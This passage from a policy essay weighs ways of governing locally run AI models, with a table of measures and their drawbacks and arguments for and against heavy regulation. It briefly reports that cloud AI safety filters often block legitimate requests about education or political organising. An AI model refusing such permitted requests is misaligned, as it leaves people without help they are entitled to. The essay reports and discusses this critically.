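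| Liability safe harbours | Developers and users who want protection | Yes, for people who fear lawsuits | Low, but victims may lose compensation |
| Tests before release | Developers | Yes, but retraining can undo some results | Delays, and some models never appear |
| Rules for hosting sites | Hosting sites | Not for copies already downloaded | Sites may remove harmless models |
| App and operating-system checks | Makers of phones, PCs and software | Partly | Less choice, and less anonymity for developers |
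| Workplace controls | Employers | Yes, on work devices | Little outside work |
| Monitoring on servers | AI providers | No | Less privacy and some mistaken refusals |
| Penalties for harmful use | The person who causes harm | Yes, after the harm | Very low if the offence is narrow |
| Resilience | Governments, suppliers and operators of essential services | Yes | Public money and checks on a few purchases |

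The drawbacks also depend on how strictly a government applies each measure. A hosting site that faces heavy fines for a single harmful model may remove thousands of harmless ones, while a site that only has to act on specific complaints will remove fewer harmless models but miss more harmful ones.

### The case for leaving local AI largely alone

Sokhansanj wants some governance of local AI, but the benefits he describes are also a good argument against regulating it heavily. Researchers have used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports and have built an offline chatbot that helps people manage high blood pressure. A lawyer who uses a local model can keep a client's documents in the office, whereas giving them to a cloud service risks a leak and perhaps the loss of legal privilege in court.

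Someone who runs a model locally also doesn't depend on a company's later decisions. A cloud provider can raise its prices, change its terms, close a service or restrict certain subjects. Sokhansanj reports that safety filters often block legitimate requests about education or political organising. Cloud providers can also record every prompt, which is dangerous for an activist whose government can demand the records.

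He hopes that local AI will weaken the power of a few technology companies over what people read and which problems get attention. The benefit is real but only partial, because many of the most popular local models come from large companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. A user can keep an old model indefinitely but still relies on a company to publish a better one. Local software can also leak data if someone has tampered with it.

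Supporters of leaving local AI largely unregulated cite these benefits and also argue that most private use affects nobody else, that the state could detect the rest only by inspecting personal computers, and that existing laws already punish fraud, harassment and violence. This argument is persuasive for everyday uses, because requiring people to register a chatbot on their own laptop would intrude on millions of people, and the few with criminal plans would ignore the rule.

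This argument is much less persuasive for an ability that would let one person kill thousands. Toner accepts that trying indefinitely to stop such abilities from spreading would be both oppressive and ineffective, but she criticises open-source advocates who end their argument there, because the danger remains. The disagreement is then about whether small models will gain such abilities before defences improve, and nobody has good evidence on that yet. In the meantime, a government can leave people's computers alone and still require developers to test their most capable models before publishing the weights. Home users would get these models later, and occasionally not at all, but would lose no privacy.
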